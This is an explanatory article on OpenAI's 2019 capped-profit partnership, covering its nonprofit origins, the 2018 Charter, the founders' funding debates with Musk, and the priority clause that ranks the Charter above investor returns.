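# OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit partnership and the clause that put its Charter above investor returns

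## OpenAI as a nonprofit and the Charter it adopted in 2018

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory, had operated as a charity since 2015. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a partnership through which investors could fund its work in return for a limited share of any profit. The charity's board kept control, and OpenAI (2019) wrote that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, ahead of their own financial stakes. The arrangement tested whether a charity could raise investors' money for an expensive technology and still put its mission first. OpenAI dropped the limit on profits in October 2025.

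Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded the charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the Nonprofit), in December 2015. According to the background facts in a federal court's 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued in Musk's lawsuit, they wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do most work better than people. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers committed $1 billion. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, traced the phrase about financial return through OpenAI's yearly tax filings and found it in every one up to 2023, four years after OpenAI first offered investors a return.

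### What a charity may do with its money

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognized the Nonprofit in November 2016 as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A charity with this status pays no federal income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. But under the Treasury regulation quoted in the IRS's technical guide, an organization no longer counts as charitable if any of its net earnings go to "private shareholders or individuals".

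A charity cannot hand its surplus to the people who run it, a rule lawyers call the non-distribution constraint. A charity can still earn more than it spends and pay its staff. The Nonprofit's bylaws allow pay for top officers that the board finds "just and reasonable". Eldar and Ørberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, describe the constraint as a commitment device that lets donors trust managers with money, because the managers cannot lawfully keep the surplus.

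A charity may also own a business, but US law restricts private foundations much more than public charities. A private foundation, which typically gets most of its money from one donor or a small group, faces a tax of up to 200% if it holds more than 20% of a business and fails to sell the excess in time. Eldar and Ørberg explain that public charities face few such limits. The IRS classified the Nonprofit as a public charity, which later left it free to control a large company. Charities often have a tax reason to keep commercial work in a separate company anyway. The Alliance for Justice points out that a charity can owe tax on business income that is not sufficiently related to its purpose.

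Raising money is harder. A charity can accept gifts and grants, and it can borrow, but the Nonprofit had no shares to sell to investors who wanted a portion of future profits.

### The 2015 certificate of incorporation

The Nonprofit filed its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a corporation, in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The certificate has eight short articles, and a copy appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which OpenAI submitted to the California attorney general.

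Article Third states that the corporation's purpose is to fund work on AI technology, from research to distribution. It states that the technology "will benefit the public" and that, "when applicable", the corporation will try to make it open source, which means publishing the software for anyone to use. It also states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

Article Fifth implements that last promise by making the Nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in Article Third and barring any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If the Nonprofit closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt organization or to a government for a public purpose. Article Sixth bars the Nonprofit from having capital stock.

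These terms restrict OpenAI's use of money more tightly than its work on AI. It is much easier to check whether a charity paid its surplus to a director than to show that a technology failed to "benefit the public", and the words "when applicable" leave the decision about open source to OpenAI. The certificate also does not mention safety, even though, according to the court's order, the founders had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". OpenAI later rewrote the purpose clause. By April 2025, when legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees published the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), the purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

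The directors had full control of the Nonprofit. Under the January 2016 bylaws, the sitting directors were also its only members, and only members could elect directors, remove them or change the bylaws. Donors had no vote. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, and California, where it held its assets, were the outside check, since they can act to protect a charity's purpose.

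### The Charter

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, after two years of work on its strategy. The Charter is a public statement of intent, with no procedure for amending it and no penalty for breaking it. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome. OpenAI could therefore fulfill its mission even if another organization built AGI first, a result that an investor in a laboratory would not normally count as success.

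The first of the Charter's four principles is "Broadly distributed benefits". Under it, OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It then wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to look after someone else's interests, such as a trustee's duty to a child whose inheritance they manage. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Fiduciary* divides it into loyalty, which means not placing the beneficiary's interests below anyone else's, and care, which means making a reasonable and diligent effort. Directors of an ordinary company owe these duties to the company and its shareholders. Humanity is a more unusual beneficiary, and specialists in charity law describe the duty of OpenAI's directors more narrowly. *The Untold Nonprofit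 Story of OpenAI*, by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, says they owe it to the nonprofit entity in light of its charitable purposes. *Not for Private Gain* argues that they owe a special duty to the public as beneficiaries, which the attorneys general can enforce. Either way, the duty comes from charity law and the certificate of incorporation, so the directors would have owed it even if OpenAI had never published a Charter.

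In the next sentence of the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission" and promised to work diligently to "minimize conflicts of interest" among its staff and other stakeholders that might get in the way of benefit for everyone. It did not promise to avoid such conflicts entirely. OpenAI would have had less need for this sentence if it had expected to rely on donations alone. The founders had already worried in 2017 that AGI would cost more than donations could cover, and they said so publicly here, eleven months before announcing OpenAI LP.

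The Charter's "Long-term safety" section committed OpenAI to doing the research that would make AGI safe and to pushing other laboratories to adopt it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

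The principle of "Technical leadership" is in tension with the commitment to stop and help a rival. OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI changes society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". There is a case for this, since a laboratory at the front can set an example and knows what is coming. But being at the front also costs the most, and a laboratory that has spent heavily to get there will find it harder to honor that commitment.

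The last principle, "Cooperative orientation", commits OpenAI to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". In 2018 that mostly meant publishing research, but OpenAI warned that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. This was a step back from 2015, when OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

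Few of these promises are precise enough for an outsider to prove that OpenAI broke them. Most describe effort, with verbs such as "strive" and "actively cooperate", so a critic could argue that OpenAI tried too little but could not identify a specific breach. The stop-and-assist promise is the closest to testable, because it ties a definite act to a definite event. OpenAI would break it by continuing to compete after publicly accepting that a careful rival would probably reach AGI within two years. Without such an admission, a breach would be open to dispute, because OpenAI would have to agree that the rival was "value-aligned" and that AGI was close, and the Charter gives nobody else the job of deciding. The promise also does not apply when the leading rival is careless, which is arguably when a race would be most dangerous.

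OpenAI has restated its stop-and-assist promise loosely. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI cited the Charter as the basis for its willingness "to merge with a value-aligned organization" even if investors received nothing, although the Charter does not mention mergers. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI that include neither the stop-and-assist promise nor a fiduciary duty to humanity. He expected periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems and wrote that OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions as it learns. The 2018 Charter remains on OpenAI's website.

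### Partnerships, companies and the contracts behind them

To bring in investors, OpenAI needed a legal form that let one party supply money while another kept control, such as a limited partnership. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Partnerships*, a limited partnership has at least one general partner and at least one limited partner. The general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. Limited partners are usually passive investors. They can lose what they put in but are not liable for the partnership's debts unless they take part in controlling the business.

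The partners' rights depend mostly on the partnership agreement, which binds them whether or not they sign it. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Partners*, an agreement can deny limited partners any vote and can allow changes to its terms without their approval. Another section of the same law, which the legal database Casemine reproduces, lets the partners expand, restrict or eliminate the fiduciary duties they would otherwise owe one another, as long as they keep a basic obligation of good faith and fair dealing. Partners in Delaware can therefore agree that the person running their business will put a cause ahead of their interests.

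A limited liability company, or LLC, offers similar freedom. Its owners, called members, can run it without accepting personal liability for its debts. Their contract is the operating agreement, which, according to Thomson Reuters, sets out the company's structure, management and decision-making. OpenAI used both forms. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain that the Nonprofit owned a small LLC, OpenAI GP LLC, which acted as general partner of OpenAI LP, putting the Nonprofit's board at the top of the structure. OpenAI also wrote its mission into the contracts lower in the structure. The first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an operating agreement for one company in the group, has a notice that ranks the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit.

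Eldar and Ørberg contrast the Nonprofit with the more familiar model of the foundations that control Rolex and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which own those companies for income and spend it on charitable work. The Nonprofit controlled its business so that the business itself would carry out the mission. Eldar and Ørberg think that model is hard to sustain once outside investors have influence over management, and that US law has few safeguards against that influence.

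Suppose a charity for clean rivers designs a cheap water filter and needs $10 million for a factory. It forms a limited partnership with itself as general partner and an investor, Maria, as limited partner. Their agreement allows Maria to receive at most $30 million, gives the charity everything beyond that, and puts clean rivers ahead of profit. In the third year, the partnership has $5 million to spare. The charity's directors could pay it to Maria, but they spend it on filters for towns that cannot afford them. Maria has little ground for complaint because she accepted those priorities when she invested.

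Then the charity wants a second factory, which would cost $100 million. The only willing investor asks for unlimited returns and a weaker duty to the rivers. If the agreement lets the general partner change its terms alone, Maria cannot block the deal, and she may well welcome it, since the limit on her own returns might also be removed. The decision is left to the charity's directors, who have to judge whether a large business with a weaker duty would clean more water than a small one with a strict duty. Only an attorney general is likely to challenge their decision.

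## Why OpenAI looked for investors, 2017 to 2018

OpenAI never received most of the $1 billion that its backers committed in 2015. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. That November, Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. His email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' messages posted on the forum LessWrong and taken mostly from the court record of Musk's lawsuit.

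Musk gave about $38 million. This included quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. He confirmed the total when questioned at the 2026 trial, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) puts his gifts at less than $45 million and other donors' gifts at more than $90 million. In total, donors gave about one seventh of the sum announced. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended one of the larger gifts, $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

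These gifts were enough to run OpenAI's laboratory in 2017. Figures on Siviq, a website that tracks nonprofits' finances, imply that the Nonprofit took in about $33 million that year and spent about $29 million. But the founders worried about later years. OpenAI was training software to play the video game Dota 2, and the software kept improving as researchers gave it more computing power. In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that a laboratory now needed a computer cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive.

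A month later Sutskever sent Musk a budget, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. He expected to pay at most $12 million to buy them and $5 million to $6 million to run them over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed that OpenAI could build AGI with "less than $10B in hardware". Donors could plausibly cover the first year's spending, but $10 billion was about 300 times what the Nonprofit took in that year.

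Google could afford such sums much more easily. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired at Tesla, estimated that Google's laboratory DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs. He thought it might be spending $500 million a year by the time he wrote. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $20 billion in 2016.

OpenAI also had to compete for researchers, and as a charity it had no shares to give them. In 2016 it offered its founding staff $275,000 a year and a small amount of stock in Y Combinator, the startup accelerator where Altman worked. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. A company with its own equity could solve that problem, regardless of how much computing power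 OpenAI needed.

### The alternatives the founders dropped

The founders first agreed on a for-profit. In July 2017, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They had also discussed a merger with Cerebras, a startup designing AI chips. Later that month, Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit doing AI research and hardware in 2018, and become a government project at an unspecified date. In August, OpenAI's software beat one of the world's best Dota players, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

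The founders often spoke of a "b-corp", apparently meaning a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose founding document commits it to a public benefit as well as to its shareholders. According to Brockman's notes of a call in September 2017, Musk wanted to move to something "essentially philanthropic" in corporate form and keep the Nonprofit in some role. Sutskever raised the idea of keeping the Nonprofit and adding an ordinary company, but he liked this less because the company would not be "beholden" to the mission. OpenAI eventually adopted something close to this arrangement, but used the partnership's contracts to bind the business to the mission.

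On 15 September 2017 Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and hold 50% to 60% of its equity. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and the other founders together would have the right to appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and that he expected his influence to fall to about 25% on a board of sixteen. In its counterclaims against him, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he justified demanding most of the equity by saying he needed $80 billion for a colony on Mars.

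Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever he now intended. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they had not pressed Musk on control earlier.

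Musk replied nine minutes later, telling them either to do something on their own or to continue as a nonprofit. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". The negotiation had collapsed over who would run the company, and none of the four had argued that OpenAI's mission ruled out a for-profit.

That left donations, and two days after the ultimatum Zilis told Musk how much each founder thought they could raise. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also reported that Karnofsky disliked the move to a for-profit and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. He mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed. Meanwhile, Musk was withholding his quarterly gifts, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder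 of LinkedIn, paid for salaries and operations.

Musk was pessimistic about the fundraising. According to Brockman's notes from November, Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that many people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He predicted that when donors "see the $10B they're going to run to the hills". He still encouraged the others to try. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he had told them it was a happy accident that the for-profit had not happened, because it could never have raised enough money either.

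In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, in which an organization sells digital tokens to the public. Zilis called the idea an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". OpenAI would have created a for-profit subsidiary for the sale and tried to raise $10 billion. Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about unintended effects. By OpenAI's account, Musk backed the plan in mid-January. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support it because it would make OpenAI and everyone associated with it lose credibility. Brockman answered that the others had been coming to the same view.

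The last alternative was Tesla, which Musk had already proposed as a home for OpenAI in late 2017. Karpathy argued for it in an email to Musk on 31 January, which Musk forwarded to Brockman and Sutskever as "exactly right". Karpathy suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", helping Tesla build self-driving cars and using the profits to pay for AI research. He thought that a for-profit OpenAI would attract plenty of investment but would lose focus on research while it built a product, and that investors might "exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

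OpenAI later said that Tesla would have provided a budget of $1 billion immediately, with more to follow. That matched the whole 2015 commitment, so the founders were considering more than the amount of money. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and the other founders were unwilling to put AGI under a company that Musk controlled. Sutskever and Brockman had also pointed out in September that Tesla had a duty to maximize its shareholders' returns, which did not match OpenAI's mission. That objection also counted against making OpenAI a conventional for-profit, since it applies to any company with ordinary shareholders.

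### Brockman's private notes

The morning after Musk's ultimatum, Altman wrote to him that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Zilis that he would like to continue with it. Both men were stating a preference, while Musk had asked for a firm commitment. But Zilis also told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would need to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else.

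Brockman kept personal notes, which Musk obtained in the lawsuit and calls a diary. In September 2017, while Musk's terms were still under consideration, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After talking to Sutskever on 6 November, he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

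Musk's lawyers argued that these notes showed the other founders secretly planning to build a for-profit without Musk while reassuring him to keep him and his money.

OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts. It argued that "committed" referred to specific terms Musk had sent through Zilis in October, under which he would get two more board seats and Brockman and Sutskever would promise not to quit for a time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. On this reading, Brockman was explaining that they should refuse because accepting those terms and then creating a for-profit anyway would be deceptive. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted the terms and had not hidden their preference for a b-corp from Musk or his staff.

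The longer extracts make the most damaging line less damaging to OpenAI. Immediately after writing that a commitment would be a lie, Brockman drafted what they should tell Musk instead: that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". That is evasive, but not a false promise. In the same notes, he ranked the options, with a b-corp under suitable control first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and leaving to start something new third. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a for-profit in November 2017 but would have accepted a well-funded nonprofit.

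Another line is harder for OpenAI to explain because of the word "correctly". In it, Brockman imagined a fight over a conversion and wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* describes an exchange that December in which the founders raised the b-corp with Musk again, but much less forcefully than Brockman had put it in private. OpenAI's commentary also leaves out the lines about reaching $1 billion and "making the billions". Those lines show that at least one founder had a personal reason to prefer a company and was thinking about it when he ranked the options, but they do not show that the computing bill was a pretext, since Sutskever had sent his budget to Musk months earlier.

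The court quoted the notes in January 2026 when it sent Musk's claims to trial. The order is not a finding that anybody lied, because a judge deciding whether to end a case early must read the evidence in favor of the side that wants it to continue, here Musk.

### The design of the partnership

By January 2018 Altman was working on a fundraising structure that did not depend on a public offering. Brockman mentioned it in an email to Musk on 31 January. He also wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", and called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. OpenAI put a similar phrase about fiduciary duty in its Charter a little over two months later.

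Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and said he would concentrate on AI at Tesla, though he kept paying OpenAI's rent. He was the founder who had insisted on control of any for-profit, and work on the design of one moved quickly after he left. In March, Zilis told Musk that Altman was considering an instrument through which four or five large corporations could invest, with returns limited to 50 times their money. She added that the corporations seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early access to OpenAI's technology. In April, she reported that Altman had settled on equity with "a fixed maximum return" in an unusual kind of subsidiary. Altman hoped to close a first round within four to six weeks, mostly with Hoffman's money.

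OpenAI raised the limit on returns before announcing it. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019, first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. If the corporations would have invested for access alone, OpenAI probably could have offered them much less than 50 times. Venture capital firms had no such side benefit, and one, Khosla Ventures, joined the first round.

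In March 2018 Altman also told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

On 31 August 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP. A term sheet summarizes the main conditions of an investment before lawyers write the full contracts. The draft was four pages long, according to The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet* (2026), and Musk admitted at trial that he had not read all of it. Under the terms Altman had described that spring, investors would hold equity in a subsidiary, with a fixed limit on what they could earn.

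Birchall looked at the term sheet and was unimpressed. He wrote to Zilis that it was a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" (Lopatto, 2026, in The Verge's live coverage of the trial). The Verge's *Birchall is actually very funny outside of court* gives a longer version of the message, where he also wrote that it was hard to tell a story in which investors were not "very focused on ROI" (return on investment). He added that he liked making money but was not sure that this fitted the narrative of a noble cause.

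Birchall worked for Musk, but he was a finance professional and sent this message to a colleague. "Plain vanilla" is an unfair description of the legal structure, because ordinary companies do not limit returns or send the excess to a charity. It is more persuasive as a prediction of how investors would behave. Very few investments return 50 times the money put in, so a limit at that level gives an investor almost the same reason to want profit as no limit. Any restraint on investors would have to come from the Nonprofit's control and the contracts.

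OpenAI formed the partnership in Delaware on 19 September 2018, almost six months before the announcement. Its original name was SummerSafe, L.P.

### How much could gifts have raised?

OpenAI has consistently said that it needed outside capital. In the March 2019 draft, it wrote that it expected to need "many billions of dollars" and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. Altman told Musk in 2022 that OpenAI had seen "no alternative to a structure change" given the capital it needed.

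The fundraising results of 2018 partly support him. Altman testified that OpenAI had aimed for $100 million in donations that year and raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). The tax figures show revenue of $49.97 million, which matches his testimony, and expenses of $51.5 million. Gifts had grown by half in a year and still covered almost all of the Nonprofit's costs, but those costs had grown by 80%. At the 2018 rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 200 years.

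People were more willing to invest than to donate. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the people he and Sutskever had approached had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, later invested $50 million, as much as the Nonprofit had raised in all of 2018, at a valuation of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the sum was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and that he wrote to his own backers to apologize for how foolhardy it looked.

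Still, 2018 was a poor test of how much OpenAI could raise from gifts. Its largest early donor had stopped his quarterly payments and then left the board, and Altman was designing an investment vehicle for most of the year. A wealthy supporter who knew that shares might soon be available had good reason to wait. Karnofsky's possible $100 million depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, so OpenAI may have lost the largest gift in prospect by planning to take investors. Companies could also donate computing power. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, and after Musk objected, it agreed to drop a requirement that OpenAI promote Microsoft products.

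OpenAI was also not about to run out of money. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. He was presumably counting pledges or investors' money, because the Nonprofit had net assets of only $2.2 million at the end of that year. Musk replied to Altman nine days later that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

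Later events supported the founders' forecast of rising costs. OpenAI says that training its language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 two years earlier. No donor had offered anything close to the money needed for such growth, and there is little reason to think one would have. Gifts could probably have supported a laboratory costing $50 million to $150 million a year. Such a laboratory could have done safety research, published its work and advised governments, but it could not have kept up with Google.

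OpenAI therefore needed capital to pursue its mission by building AGI first or close to first, an approach the founders had already chosen in the Charter's principle of technical leadership. A laboratory that aimed only to help others build AGI safely, which the Charter also counted as success, could have operated on donations.

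## What the 2019 agreement said

Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI LP in a blog post on 11 March 2019. OpenAI wrote there that it knew of no legal structure that would let it raise capital and still serve its mission, so it had designed a "capped-profit" company. The partnership now employed most of OpenAI's staff, about 100 people, including the safety and policy teams. The Nonprofit governed the partnership and ran some educational programs and policy initiatives.

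Most of OpenAI's work had moved into a business that could pay investors. The Nonprofit's certificate of incorporation still barred private gain there, but it did not bind OpenAI LP, so the partnership's contracts had to protect the mission.

### The announced terms

The Nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP through OpenAI GP LLC, although OpenAI's announcement called the Nonprofit the general partner. The limited partners were the investors and the employees, who received what OpenAI called "startup-like equity". Both groups accepted a limit on their returns, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Returns above the limits went to the Nonprofit.

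OpenAI wrote that the "primary fiduciary obligation" of the partnership, OpenAI LP, was to advance the aims of the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements that put this obligation first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The word "primary" implies that OpenAI LP also had lesser obligations, presumably including some to its investors.

Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

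The board had eight members in March 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI LP, and the other five were Karnofsky, Hoffman, Zilis, the technology executive Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. At most three of the eight could hold stakes. If three did, the remaining five would decide on payouts, and three votes would be enough if the board used a simple majority.

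These rules covered only conflicts that came from holding equity, because OpenAI defined an "independent" director narrowly, as Chan Loui points out, as one without equity in the for-profit. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he did not plan to take any equity because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted", though he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI. A chief executive without equity could still vote on payouts to the investors he had courted and the staff he managed. OpenAI also did not explain whether an investment in OpenAI LP by Hoffman's charitable foundation counted as a stake of his own.

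OpenAI kept the right to change the board's control, the duty to the Charter, the limits on returns and the voting rules. Before describing them, it wrote that it hoped "what we describe below" would work until it had completed its mission, but that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It presented only its commitment to the mission as permanent, and called that commitment both legal and personal.

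This flexibility was defensible because OpenAI was trying out a structure it had invented, and a rule that seemed sensible in 2019 might later have obstructed the mission. But OpenAI did not explain how much could change before an update to the "implementation" became a change to the commitment. The directors would have to decide that, possibly while trying to raise money from investors who wanted different terms.

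### The purple notice

OpenAI wrote that its employee and investor paperwork began with "big purple boxes", and it included a picture of one in the announcement. The box summarized the priority clause, which ranks the mission and the Charter above profit.

An early version of the clause appears in the term sheet that Altman sent Musk on 31 August 2018, which already had a purple warning box at the top. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, quotes very similar language as proof that investors had known the mission came before profit. OpenAI also put the clause at the top of the agreements for two companies it used from 2023. OpenAI Global, LLC replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors, and Aestas, LLC, judging by its terms, held interests for employees.

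| | Draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, August 2018 | Notice for OpenAI Global, LLC, 2023 | Notice for Aestas, LLC, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose duty comes before profit | "Our duty" | "The Company's duty" | "The Company's duty" |
| What the duty is to | "These principles" and the mission | The mission and the Charter's principles | The mission and the Charter's principles |
| Who has no claim on reinvested cash | The limited partners | The members | The members |
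| Donation warning | Yes, naming OpenAI LP | Yes, naming OpenAI Global, LLC | No |

The clause describes the duty of whoever runs the business. Investors and employees promise only to accept that the business will serve humanity, not to serve it themselves. In the 2018 draft, "our duty" could refer to the partnership, the Nonprofit or both. The draft is clearer about the directors, whose fiduciary duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". An investor who lost money through a board decision could not accuse the directors of disloyalty to him, because he had agreed that they owed him no loyalty.

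The clause then ranks this duty above "any obligation to generate a profit". This wording is narrower than OpenAI's public description, under which limited partners could lose their whole stake for the sake of the Charter. The clause does not affect obligations to repay a loan or pay a supplier, because those are not obligations to generate a profit. Arguably, it also does not affect the formula for dividing a payout once the board has decided to make one.

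Ranking the mission above profit matters only when the two conflict, and directors could often argue that they did not. The Charter's principle of technical leadership required OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, which cost billions of dollars. A director who wanted to launch a lucrative product could say that the revenue would pay for computing power to serve the mission. That might be true, but the clause contains no test of whether the argument is sincere, which is probably its biggest weakness.

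In the next sentence of the draft, OpenAI warned that it might never make a profit and added that it had no duty to make one. Any startup might give that warning, but disclaiming the duty is unusual because most people form a business partnership to make a profit. The disclaimer prevents an investor from arguing later that OpenAI should have charged more, sold more or started selling sooner.

OpenAI was also free to reinvest "any or all" of its cash flow in research and development or related expenses, without any obligation to the limited partners. If OpenAI LP ended a year with $300 million to spare, its board could spend all of it on computers, and do the same every following year. The limited partners would keep their right to share in any future payout, but they could not demand one.

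This term probably cost venture capital investors less than it seems. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends. Their investors usually make money by selling shares that have risen in value, so they often want the company to reinvest. The term is also limited to research and related expenses, and does not expressly allow the Nonprofit to take the $300 million for unrelated charitable work while the investors wait.

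The 2023 notices refer readers to Section 6.4 of each agreement for details. Not For Private Gain (2025) noted in a follow-up letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the operating agreement of OpenAI's main for-profit company was still not public. The people the mission was meant to benefit could therefore read only a summary of the priority clause.

### Dating the donation warning

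The best-known part of the paperwork is the warning that it "would be wise" to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Chan Loui quotes the warning, without dating it, when describing the structure OpenAI created in 2019. The widely quoted version names OpenAI Global, LLC, which did not exist in 2019.

The trial exhibits show that OpenAI had drafted the warning by August 2018, before it formed the partnership that September. The August term sheet has the same sentence, with the name OpenAI LP, in a box marked "Important warning". In that box, OpenAI also described the investment as high-risk and told investors that they could lose what they put in.

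The sentence was probably in the papers signed in 2018 and 2019, since it was in both OpenAI's 2018 draft and its 2023 notice for OpenAI Global. However, a term sheet is only a proposal, and the papers that investors signed could have been different.

Shortly before the announcement in March 2019, Altman wrote to Musk that investors "should never expect a profit". The message is evidence of how Altman described the deal, but it does not establish the wording of any contract.

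The warning does not legally turn an investment into a gift. Investors in OpenAI LP had a right to a large return if the business succeeded, whereas donors to the Nonprofit would get nothing back. Only the donors could deduct the money from their taxable income. The warning mainly makes it harder for an investor to claim that OpenAI hid the risk. It is also slightly at odds with the rest of the term sheet, in which OpenAI summarized its planned revenue and how it might commercialize its technology.

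The warning may be missing from the Aestas notice because employees earned their interests by working and had no investment to think of as a donation. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement for Aestas, however, members could not sell their interests or withdraw without the company's consent. A member who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company or lose the entire interest. An employee who resigned because OpenAI had put profit ahead of the Charter would therefore have had a strong financial reason not to sue.

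### Why Delaware law allowed the clause

OpenAI needed the priority clause partly because, under Delaware law, a general partner owes duties of loyalty and care to the partnership and its limited partners unless the partners agree otherwise. A general partner who gave up the limited partners' profits to benefit the rest of humanity could breach those duties.

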